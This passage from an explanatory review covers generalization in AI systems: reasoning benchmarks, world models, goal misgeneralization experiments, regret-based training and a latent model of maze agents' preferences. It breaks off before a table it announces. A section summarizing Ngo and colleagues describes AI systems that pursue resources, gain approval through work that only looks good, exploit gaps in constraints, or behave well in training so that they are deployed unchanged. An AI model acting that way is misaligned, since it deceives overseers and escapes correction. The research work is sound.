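*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset that separates new elements from new combinations. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing picture from eight candidates. A program generates the puzzles from rules with three parts: a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, "progression, shape, colour" means the shapes get steadily darker or lighter along a row or column. There are 29 possible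 rules, and a puzzle can combine up to four.

Because the rules are explicit, the researchers could leave particular ones out of training. The results below are from their best network, which compares the pictures in pairs. The last column is for a version that also learned to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle.

| What is new in the test puzzles | Accuracy on familiar kinds of puzzle | Accuracy on the test puzzles | The same, when also trained to name the parts |
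|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the individual pictures | 63.0% | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| Sizes or colours between those seen | 79.0% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Two known rules that never occurred together | 63.9% | 41.9% | 56.3% |
| Two attributes that never had rules together | 46.7% | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| A rule whose three parts are all known | 63.4% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
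| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Sizes or colours beyond those seen | 69.3% | 17.2% | 15.5% |

Random guessing gives 12.5 per cent accuracy. The test sets differ in difficulty, so Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores between them. The drop from the first column to the second is more informative.

The network could partly combine two rules it knew, but could barely assemble a known relation, object and attribute into a new rule. When training included no rules about the colour of shapes, it did no better than chance on them, although it had seen coloured shapes and learned rules about the colour of lines. In its training puzzles, any change in the colour of shapes was only a distraction, so learning to ignore such changes would not have hurt its performance there.

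Naming the parts helped with new combinations of known rules but hardly helped with new rules. In the test of new rules with familiar parts, it raised accuracy from 63 to 80 per cent on familiar puzzles but by only about one point on held-out puzzles. A developer who looked only at the familiar puzzles would have expected a much larger improvement on the held-out ones.

Barrett and colleagues think that a person who could apply a relation to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to shapes too. They didn't test this, and they considered a human baseline misleading because people don't practise on hundreds of thousands of such puzzles first. The network is also very small and old by current standards. The study is still useful for its method, which shows that cases of "familiar elements, new arrangement" vary widely in difficulty.

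### Letter strings with an altered alphabet

Letter-string puzzles test reasoning about relations in text. For example, if "abc" changes to "abd", what should "ijk" change to? Most people answer "ijl", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, matched or outperformed college students on most of its analogy tests, including letter-string puzzles.

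The ordinary alphabet appears often in internet text, so a model might solve letter-string analogies without a general concept of "next in order". In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore changed the order of the letters or replaced them with symbols. Suppose the alphabet runs k, t, a, q, m, e, z. If "kta" changes to "ktq", then "qme" should change to "qmz". Someone still using the ordinary alphabet would answer "qmf". People did nearly as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one, while GPT-3 and two later OpenAI models did much worse.

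Webb and colleagues replied that an altered alphabet also requires keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar list, and that these models did this badly for other reasons. They reported that GPT-4 solved such puzzles about as well as people when it could write and run code. Lewis and Mitchell had already found that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet. This weakens the reply for the simplest puzzles, but not for puzzles that require counting more than one letter ahead.

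The two sides disagree about what counts as analogical ability. If analogy means finding the right relation, then code that looks up positions is a legitimate aid, like pencil and paper. If it also requires applying the relation reliably to any elements, then the models' failures without code are failures of analogy. The second definition matters more for forecasting, at least when the deployed system will not have such code. All the models in this dispute are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

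### ARC-AGI and what 2026 changed

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests go further by giving every puzzle its own rule. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects and counting, so most of the novelty is in how these ideas combine.

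The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026) described leading models as close to people on the first version of the ARC tests and far worse on the other two. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. Both findings are now out of date. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual competition on the second version rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in December 2026. The table gives scores on the third version.

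| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves the model's reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, so GPT-6 Astra's lower score there probably reflects lost memory more than an inability to understand the games. The higher score was achieved with a harness, which is software that surrounds the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this software retains the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, but the reasoning itself still comes from the model. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the higher score to the harness. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median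 person on 96 per cent of levels.

Smaller systems have done well by testing explicit rules. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open model. For the grid puzzles, the agents write programs and check them against the examples. In the games, they try short series of actions and record which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. They scored 87 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, without training on the test games.

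Some AI systems can now handle familiar elements in new relations, but they get examples or feedback for each new rule and can discard a wrong guess. The invoice assistant has to act on its first self-approved invoice without examples or feedback.

### World models and new combinations of state and action

Two 2026 studies examine agents that must rely on what they learned earlier. The first, *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), tests world models, which predict how an action will change a situation and so let an agent compare plans before acting. The researchers trained world models on recordings of experts doing simulated tasks, then gave the models new goals in the same environments. They checked that positions and actions in the new tasks stayed within the ranges seen in training, so that only the combinations were rare.

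In one task, called Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target. Whenever the expert is far from the block, it moves towards it. If π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, then the recordings show the next state s′ with probability

P(s′ | s) = sum over actions a of P(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s)

A model can fit the left-hand side well without using the action it receives, because the expert nearly always makes the same choice. The model then learns what the expert does without learning the effects of actions. To check for this, Nam and colleagues replaced the recorded action with others and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. It changed less where the expert's behaviour was most uniform. They note that a small change doesn't prove the predictions are wrong.

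They also tested simpler models that received the true positions of everything instead of images, which removes perception errors. The table shows how often a planner using one model of each type reached its goal, first on the training task and then on the new one.

| Training task and new task | Must the agent handle the object? | True positions supplied | Images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, then Avoid-T | No | 93%, then 100% | 85%, then 27% |
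| Push-T, then Stack-T | Yes | 93%, then 71% | 85%, then 46% |
| Insert-Peg, then Avoid-Peg | No | 74%, then 92% | 27%, then 28% |
| Insert-Peg, then Extract-Peg | Yes | 74%, then 17% | 27%, then 6% |
| Cube, then Cube-Hop | No | 30%, then 95% | 31%, then 7% |
| Cube, then Cube-Diagonal | Yes | 30%, then 19% | 31%, then 27% |

With true positions, recombination worked when the agent only had to move freely and got worse when it had to handle an object. Some of this difference must come from the difficulty of the tasks, since novelty can hardly explain a rise from 30 to 95 per cent on Cube-Hop. A model trained directly on each new task would have been a better comparison. Prediction errors show a similar contrast on Push-T. They were 476 times as large on Stack-T as on the training task, where the error was tiny, but only 1.2 times as large on Avoid-T.

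The image-based model in the table did badly on Avoid-T even though the task needs only free movement. Another image-based model kept its success rate at 85 per cent on that task. It had been trained to work out which action led from one state to the next, which may have made it less likely to ignore actions. Its success rate still fell to 32 per cent on Stack-T.

Nam and colleagues suggest a condition under which recombination should succeed. Suppose the next value of each part k of the situation depends on only a few inputs, uₖ. A new overall combination is then harmless if every uₖ falls within the range the model saw in training, under the same physical conditions (free movement, say, or contact). If the model has learned each of these small mechanisms with an error of at most εₖ, its total error is at most

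√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + εₙ²)

This more precise form of coverage requires training to include only the combinations of elements that jointly affect some outcome. An agent's horizontal movement in open space may not depend on where the block is, so the two can vary independently. When the agent pushes the block, the result depends on the position of both. Likewise, whether an approval counts as independent depends on the approver and the payee together, so seeing the manager's name in each role separately is not enough. However, the condition assumes that the model has found the right mechanisms, and the experiments on action sensitivity suggest that it may not have.

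### Small abstract states that carry over to larger tasks

In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) study an agent that treats many different situations as the same. Their main example resembles the children's game of hot and cold. The agent moves on an endless grid towards a hidden goal, and after each step it learns only whether it got closer. It starts within three steps of the goal in training and 50 steps away in the test.

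The agent chose each move based on its last few moves and the feedback on them. With a memory of one or two steps, it made many mistakes because the history was too short to indicate the goal's direction. Four steps worked much better. Longer memories led to more mistakes because distant starting points produced sequences that had never occurred in training, and the agent responded to these by moving at random. A memory of the right length preserves the goal's direction without the agent's exact position.

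Mustakim and Lehnert also prove a bound on how much reward the agent loses in the new task compared with the best possible policy. In simplified form,

loss ≤ [1 / (1 − γ)] × (merging error + transfer error)

where γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. Merging error comes from treating situations alike that should be kept apart. Transfer error comes from differences between the merged task in training and in the test. A finer description reduces the first but can increase the second.

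This result is evidence about what a good abstraction makes possible, not about whether an agent would learn one. The researchers chose how much the agent remembered, and they calculated its policy by listing every possible sequence instead of having it learn by trial and error. They leave algorithms for finding such abstractions to future work.

A second example shows why a small set of abstract states is not enough. An agent starts somewhere on a line and sees a sign that points left or right towards the goal. After training on both signs close to the goal, it can reach the goal from any distance. If every training start is on the same side of the goal, the agent never learns what the other sign means, even if it learns to ignore distance.

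The invoice assistant is in the second position. Suppose it reduces each invoice to whether the approver and the payee are the same person. It can then handle new suppliers, languages and layouts, as long as the approver and payee are different people. But they were different in every training invoice, so the training data doesn't determine what the assistant should do when they are the same. If it only records whether a manager approved the invoice, it will pay the self-approved one. This simpler description generalizes more widely, but it omits the relation between approver and payee that the company cares about.

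### Does a solved puzzle show that the system has the intended concept?

Very different systems can score points on the same relational test. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13 per cent on public puzzles from the second version of ARC-AGI with a program that searches for short rules and contains no neural network. Faisal reports 36 per cent on a public leaderboard for a network with only 76 million parameters. In the 2018 matrix study, a network that saw only the eight candidate answers, without the puzzle, was right 22 per cent of the time, well above chance, so it got some answers right without using any relation between the pictures in the grid.

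A score is better evidence that a person or model is using a particular concept when the plausible alternatives would give different answers. For example, problems with altered alphabets can distinguish "next in this order" from "next in the usual alphabet".

A model's written rules can also provide evidence. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described unfamiliar games with compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking their state. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this impressive but says nobody yet knows how robust it is. A researcher could test this by changing one mechanism halfway through a game and checking whether the model revises the corresponding rule and whether its next moves follow the revision. If it does both, the rule is probably guiding its behaviour. However, the result would apply only to games, where the model knows it has to look for hidden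 rules.

That knowledge is similar to Gick and Holyoak's hint. Someone solving a puzzle knows that some relation matters, but an assistant processing an ordinary batch of invoices has no such cue. The company could measure the effect of a hint by giving the assistant the same self-approved invoices twice, once without comment and once with a reminder to check who approved each payment. The rate of correct decisions without the reminder is the one to expect in deployment, and the gap between the two rates shows how often the assistant could have made the comparison but didn't.

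## Why training can leave an agent's goal undetermined

Some systems use their abilities well but pursue a goal their designers didn't intend. Researchers have studied this mostly in small game-playing agents, where they control the rewards and situations used in training.

### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. But the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

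After training, the agents played these levels well. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that had lost its competence would have died or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues counted those failures separately from runs in which the agent missed the coin but reached the end. Because an agent running to the right hits some coins by accident, they also calculated how often it would miss an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed visible coins less often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence on them.

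Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much less likely to run past it, and larger shares reduced this further. There is no reason to expect 2 per cent to be enough in other settings. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, the researchers placed the cheese within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted perfectly where the cheese was.

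Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to separate the two kinds of failure. A goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and

P(path | agent) > P(path | device)

The left-hand side is the probability that something heading towards a goal would take the observed path, averaged over the possible goals. The right-hand side is the probability that something following a fixed rule, such as "turn left at a wall", would take that path, averaged over such rules. In a test on a grid, a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The researchers constructed these paths instead of recording trained agents, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

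### Keys, chests and a needless question

While the CoinRun agent learned to pursue a place, an agent in another of the experiments learned to pursue keys, which were a means to the intended goal of opening chests. The agent moved through a maze collecting keys, each of which opened one chest, and earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

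In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Training never directly rewarded collecting keys, but when keys are scarce, collecting them all is nearly always a good idea. An agent also comes across keys more often than it earns a reward, which may make "collect keys" easier to learn than "open chests".

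Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model trained without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked for 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?" and only then gave the answer, although the researchers had instructed it to answer once it had all the values. The samples fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer". Current models probably wouldn't make this mistake, but any set of examples can omit the case that would distinguish two rules.

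The rewards and examples in these experiments were correct. Bengio and colleagues distinguish such failures from goal misspecification, in which the developer gives the system an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal. They describe one experiment with a misspecified goal, in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

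It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether training left its goal undetermined or rewarded the wrong behaviour. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that its fine-tuning contained few harmful questions, so the goal of giving informative answers fitted the feedback. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one.

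### Two goals with the same best policy

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states the problem as a lemma. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal for a goal if no other policy achieves more of that goal on average. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution of situations used in training. Suppose also that under some new distribution, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. If the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, it may return one that pursues the second goal.

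The proof uses an agent that is optimal for the second goal everywhere. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for the first goal throughout training, so the method may return it. The agent then does very badly on the first goal under the new distribution.

In a small version of CoinRun, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, three steps from each end, and has three moves. The designer wants it to reach the coin. The other candidate goal is to reach the right-hand end.

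| Position of the coin | Best moves for reaching the coin | Best moves for reaching the right end | Does an agent heading for the right end get the coin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right end (all of training) | Right, right, right | Right, right, right | Yes |
| One step to the right | Several sequences, including right, right, right | Right, right, right | Yes |
| Left end | Left, left, left | Right, right, right | No |

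If the coin is always at the right end of the level, no amount of training can separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end. Placing the coin one step to the agent's right doesn't help either, because an agent heading for the end collects it on the way. The designer needs a level where an agent pursuing the wrong goal gets less reward.

The lemma establishes that either agent is possible, but not which is more likely. It assumes a training method that favours none of the agents that are optimal in training, whereas real methods have inductive biases. Shah and colleagues say that their own framework also does not predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that depend on simpler features or that provide success more often. When they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem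 and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Someone who already knew how strongly such agents respond to colour could have forecast that choice. Brown and Young look for ways to make such forecasts, using agents from more than 100 training pipelines.

Better feedback doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Suppose developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then fit the labels equally well. They give different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where the developers most need the system. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that,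 under its assumptions, every agent that is optimal in training will then repeat the engineer's mistakes, so training does determine the goal, but it is the wrong one.

### What an agent's behaviour leaves open

Watching the agent on more training levels won't reveal its goal, and even watching it fail may not. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, its goal could have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end, because the wall had always been on the right.

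To separate these two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. But its network also has a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each position. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and seeing a coin made no detectable difference to those values. A forecaster who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

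Theoretical results have similar limits. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to do well under every change to its environment must have learned how causes and effects work there. Their proof takes the agent's goal as given, so strong performance is evidence about the agent's model of the world more than about its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) put bounds on an agent's behaviour in new conditions, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that they consider only goals that stay statistically correlated with the intended one after the shift. Moving the coin to the left end of the corridor breaks that correlation.

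### Choosing levels that separate the goals

If agents need levels where pursuing the wrong goal scores poorly on the right one, training could search for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines a level as distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal scores substantially below the best possible score on the right goal. In the corridor, only the level with the coin at the left end is distinguishing.

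Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one level in a hundred is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal on every level loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score may produce this agent. In general, training can produce an agent with the wrong goal whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best average score. This extends the lemma to training data that contains some evidence against the wrong goal, but too little to remove it.

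The alternative is to choose levels by the agent's regret:

regret = best possible score on the level − the agent's score

A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin lies out of its way, so the adversary supplies more such levels until the agent changes. Regret is zero on levels that no agent can solve, so the adversary has no reason to pick them, whereas a search for low scores could fill training with them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within some margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average score on any mixture of the available levels will be within the same margin of the best possible.

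They tested the idea on three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With ordinary sampling, agents in a game with cheese in a corner and in a version of keys and chests pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the third game, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. All the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent in the corner game. The best of them, which also created new levels by editing existing ones and used the exact maximum score for each level, worked at every share tested in all three games.

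In practice, an adversary usually has to estimate the maximum score on a level, for example from the highest score the agent has achieved there. In keys and chests, this made the editing method do worse than ordinary sampling. A distinguishing level in that environment has few chests, so the agent seldom gets a high score by chance. The adversary then underestimates the maximum score, and therefore the agent's regret.

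The search also can't find situations that the level generator never produces. When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, the method worked only if its edits could create some. The method also depends on the reward being correct in those levels. A generator for the invoice assistant might well produce self-approved invoices. But the company describes the task as paying whatever a manager has approved. If the reward follows that description, paying a self-approved invoice involves no regret, so the search would do nothing to correct the assistant.

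*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on levels with the coin at the end, then continued to learn on levels from the test environment without any information about reward. Afterwards, it pursued the coin correctly. This approach requires access to the new situations before deployment, so it does not show that an agent can generalize to situations it has never seen.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the data distribution, along with the loss function, as part of the stand-in for the developer's true objective. The experiments on regret support this view, because changing how often each level appeared changed the goal the agent learned, even though the reward stayed the same.

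### Goals at larger scales

Realistic training cases in which an AI system runs a large company for ten years are much harder to generate than another maze, so the system's goals in that role will depend on how the goals it learned from smaller tasks generalize. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that harmful goals are likely to generalize to larger scales and that the goals and constraints meant to prevent harm are likely to fail there.

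They expect capable systems to represent outcomes internally, predict which plans lead to which outcomes, and choose plans that lead to favoured outcomes. Because these representations are abstract, they and any goals formulated in terms of them will also apply in unfamiliar situations. For example, people grow up seeking approval from those around them, and some later seek it from millions of strangers through social media.

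Some of the goals that extend this way will be bad. Many tasks require resources, so training may reinforce acquiring resources for its own sake, as it reinforced collecting keys. Supervisors will also sometimes reward work that only looks good, which favours the goal of making people believe the system has behaved well.

The system may also learn constraints and positive goals, such as obedience. Ngo and colleagues doubt that these will hold, because a system that strongly pursues a misaligned goal will exploit even small gaps in whatever restrains it. For example, an assistant that wants to clear invoices quickly, but has learned not to pay without a manager's approval, could ask for approval from the same manager who sent the bill. As systems become able to act in more kinds of situations, they find more such strategies, and obedience has to rule out every harmful one. The system must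 therefore be motivated to care that people would object, as well as understand that they would.

The first step was speculative in 2022, and Ngo and colleagues said the extent to which existing networks had goals in this sense was an open question. The CoinRun agent is a poor example of a network with such goals, since its two parts favoured different things and neither had much to do with coins. It was also a small network trained on a single game. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra describes unfamiliar games in compact logical rules. This makes it more plausible that current models have suitable abstract concepts, but it does not show whether their goals are formulated in those concepts.

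The next step, from abstract concepts to larger scales, is weaker. If every training task is small, "earn money for this shop this week" and "earn as much money as possible" may have the same optimal policies, and the lemma then allows either goal. The second is simpler to state, which might favour it, but the first describes what the system experienced, and nothing in training taught it to plan beyond the week. Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions mostly in English and then also followed them in French, but this changed the tasks' surface features, not their size. They also note that companies may train systems directly on long and ambitious tasks, in which case the goals would not need to generalize to larger scales.

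The French example raises a further difficulty because the goal that generalized there was obedience. If abstract concepts help goals extend to new situations, they should do so for good goals as well as bad ones. The best reply is that a system pursuing money needs only one strategy that works, while a constraint fails if it misses one harmful strategy. However, this assumes that the misaligned goal is already the stronger one. A system that cared mainly about being honest would use its abilities to find honest ways of working, and gaps in its other constraints would matter less.

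To make constraints less brittle, Shah and colleagues suggest that a system keep track of all the goals that fit its training and ask a person whenever those goals would lead to different actions. Such an invoice assistant would hold a self-approved bill, because paying it would fit one candidate goal but violate another. The drawback is that in a new enough situation, an action will nearly always conflict with at least one candidate goal, so the system would keep asking for help.

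Ngo and colleagues give a second reason to expect broad goals. A system that had such a goal and knew it was in training might behave well so that people would deploy it and leave its goal unchanged, and training would reward this behavior. Behaving well for this reason requires much more of the system than running to the right does. If it happened, choosing levels by regret wouldn't help, since a system that behaves well on every training level would have zero regret on all of them.

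In a small experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent's goal became harmful as the agent grew more capable. The agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While it was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more. Once it became skilled, it cut down almost every tree and then earned close to nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. It could recover only because its training continued and the trees slowly grew back. In a version where the trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down.

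## How a maze agent's training history predicts the objects it pursues

An agent that earns reward only for reaching red crosses may learn to pursue anything red, anything cross-shaped, or only red crosses. The reward doesn't determine which of these it learns, but the outcome may still be predictable. Brown and Young trained 298 agents on objects of this kind and recorded what they pursued when given a choice. They then developed latent policy gradients, a method that predicts an agent's choices from the objects it trained on and their order.

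### Coloured shapes in a maze

Each maze is an eight-by-eight grid of cells, about a fifth of them walls. The agent and a goal object start in random free cells, and the agent sees the maze as a small colour image. The CoinRun agent learned to head for a fixed place, but these agents could not, because the goal can be anywhere. The agents were convolutional neural networks, a common design for processing images, with 4.8 million weights. They were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

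Each training object was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. Some agents trained on a single object, such as a red cross. Others went through a second stage with a new goal. In some stages, the maze also contained a distractor, an object that was not the goal.

For the tests, Brown and Young added the colour green and two more shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which can be paired in 276 ways. Each agent faced every pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached one object, the other or neither.

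### Reducing 276 choices to 24 scores

The agents' choices could have been incoherent. An agent might have picked crosses over rings, rings over pluses and pluses over crosses, and then no ranking of the objects would have described its behaviour. To check, Brown and Young used Elo scores, a system best known for rating chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

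P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points corresponds to a probability of 91 per cent. Reaching neither object counts as another competitor with a score of zero, so a negative score means the agent tends not to pursue that object. The average score was negative.

Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs and used them to predict which object it preferred in the rest. Excluding near-ties, these predictions were correct for 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among 24 objects, although they had trained to reach at most two of them.

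That figure measures consistency and is not yet a forecast, because the scores come from watching an agent make about 200 choices among unfamiliar pairs. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda that accompanies the study, describes the next step, predicting the scores from information about training alone.

### Salient features and persistent values

To see which features the agents had learned to pursue, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature. A feature is salient if an agent trained on a goal with that feature also pursues other objects that have it. On average, shape was more salient than colour, and the cross was the most salient shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects.

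There were exceptions. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black objects relied on shape, probably because the maze walls are black too.

Salience may partly reflect which features a network learns first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) tested this by training networks on a harder feature before an easier one. This narrowed the gap between the two features, but the easier one still dominated the networks' internal activity. According to *Representation biases* (2025), how common a feature is in the data also affects how the network represents it. These results are about what a network represents, which may differ from what an agent pursues.

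Agents trained in two stages kept many of their earlier preferences. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to pursue crosses, but it still preferred blue objects and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal had much higher scores than in otherwise similar agents whose first goal lacked them. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more of the test objects.

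When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and its preference for the new feature stayed weak. For example, after an agent had learned to pursue a red object of another shape, training on a red cross made it value red more than before. It valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained on the red cross from the start. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no features in common.

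The agents' training curves suggest why. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. But some agents showed no drop, because they were already pursuing a feature of the new goal and had little left to learn from the second stage.

### Deriving latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method replaces an agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes those numbers. They are latent variables, which nobody observes directly, and they are useful only insofar as they predict behaviour.

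Describe an object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with 1 for the features it has and 0 for the others. Let w be the list of ten latent numbers. The agent's value for the object is

v = φ · Sw

where S is the saliency matrix, a ten-by-ten table that determines how strongly each latent number affects the value of each feature. It is the same for all agents, while w depends on the agent's training.

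The preference function turns values into behaviour. If the maze contains one object, the probability that the agent reaches it is

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

With two objects, the probability of choosing A is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The simulated agent learns by adjusting w in small steps to increase

J = p + τ × h(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

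The first term is the probability of reaching the goal. The second is the entropy of the agent's behaviour, which is largest when p is one half. It keeps the agent from becoming completely certain, and τ sets its strength. Without this term, the value of the goal would rise forever.

To find the direction of each step, we apply the chain rule. The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p). Since (1 − p)/p equals e⁻ᵛ, this simplifies to 1 − τv. The derivative of p with respect to v is p(1 − p), and the derivative of v with respect to w is Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The change in w is therefore proportional to

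(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

The first factor shrinks as the goal's value approaches 1/τ, where learning stops. The second affects only the speed. The direction, Sᵀφ, depends on the goal's features and stays the same throughout the stage, so training moves w along a straight line until v reaches 1/τ. Solving for that point gives

w after = w before + [(1/τ − v before) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

The settings of w that give the new goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a flat surface, called a hyperplane, perpendicular to Sᵀφ. Each stage of training therefore projects w onto this hyperplane, meaning it moves w to the nearest point on it. This is the smallest change to the latent numbers that gives the new goal its target value.

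Starting from zero, training on a goal φ gives another object φ′ the value

(1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The matrix SSᵀ measures similarity between objects. Its diagonal entries give the strength of each feature, and the others describe how training on one feature affects the value of another. Osherson and colleagues had to get their similarities from people's ratings, while Brown and Young estimate theirs from the behaviour of trained agents.

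### Red cross, then blue cross

A simplified example shows how the formula produces both persistence and blocking. Suppose all latent numbers start at zero and the target value 1/τ is 1. Let S have a weight of 1 for every colour, 2 for every shape and zero everywhere else, so features don't affect each other.

The agent first trains on a red cross. Sᵀφ has an entry of 1 for red and 2 for cross, and its squared length is 1² + 2² = 5. The object's value must rise from 0 to 1, so the latent number for red becomes 1/5 and the latent number for cross becomes 2/5. The weights multiply these numbers again, so red contributes 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 to an object's value and cross contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A red ring therefore has a value of 0.2, and a blue cross has a value of 0.8.

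The agent then trains on the blue cross, whose value is 0.2 short of the target. Blue gains 0.2 × 1/5 = 0.04, and cross gains 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.16, which raises it to 0.96. The blue cross is now worth 1. The red cross is worth 0.2 + 0.96 = 1.16, because the second stage did not reduce the value of red.

The table compares this result with two simpler forecasts, one made as if both goals were trained at the same time and one based only on the last goal.

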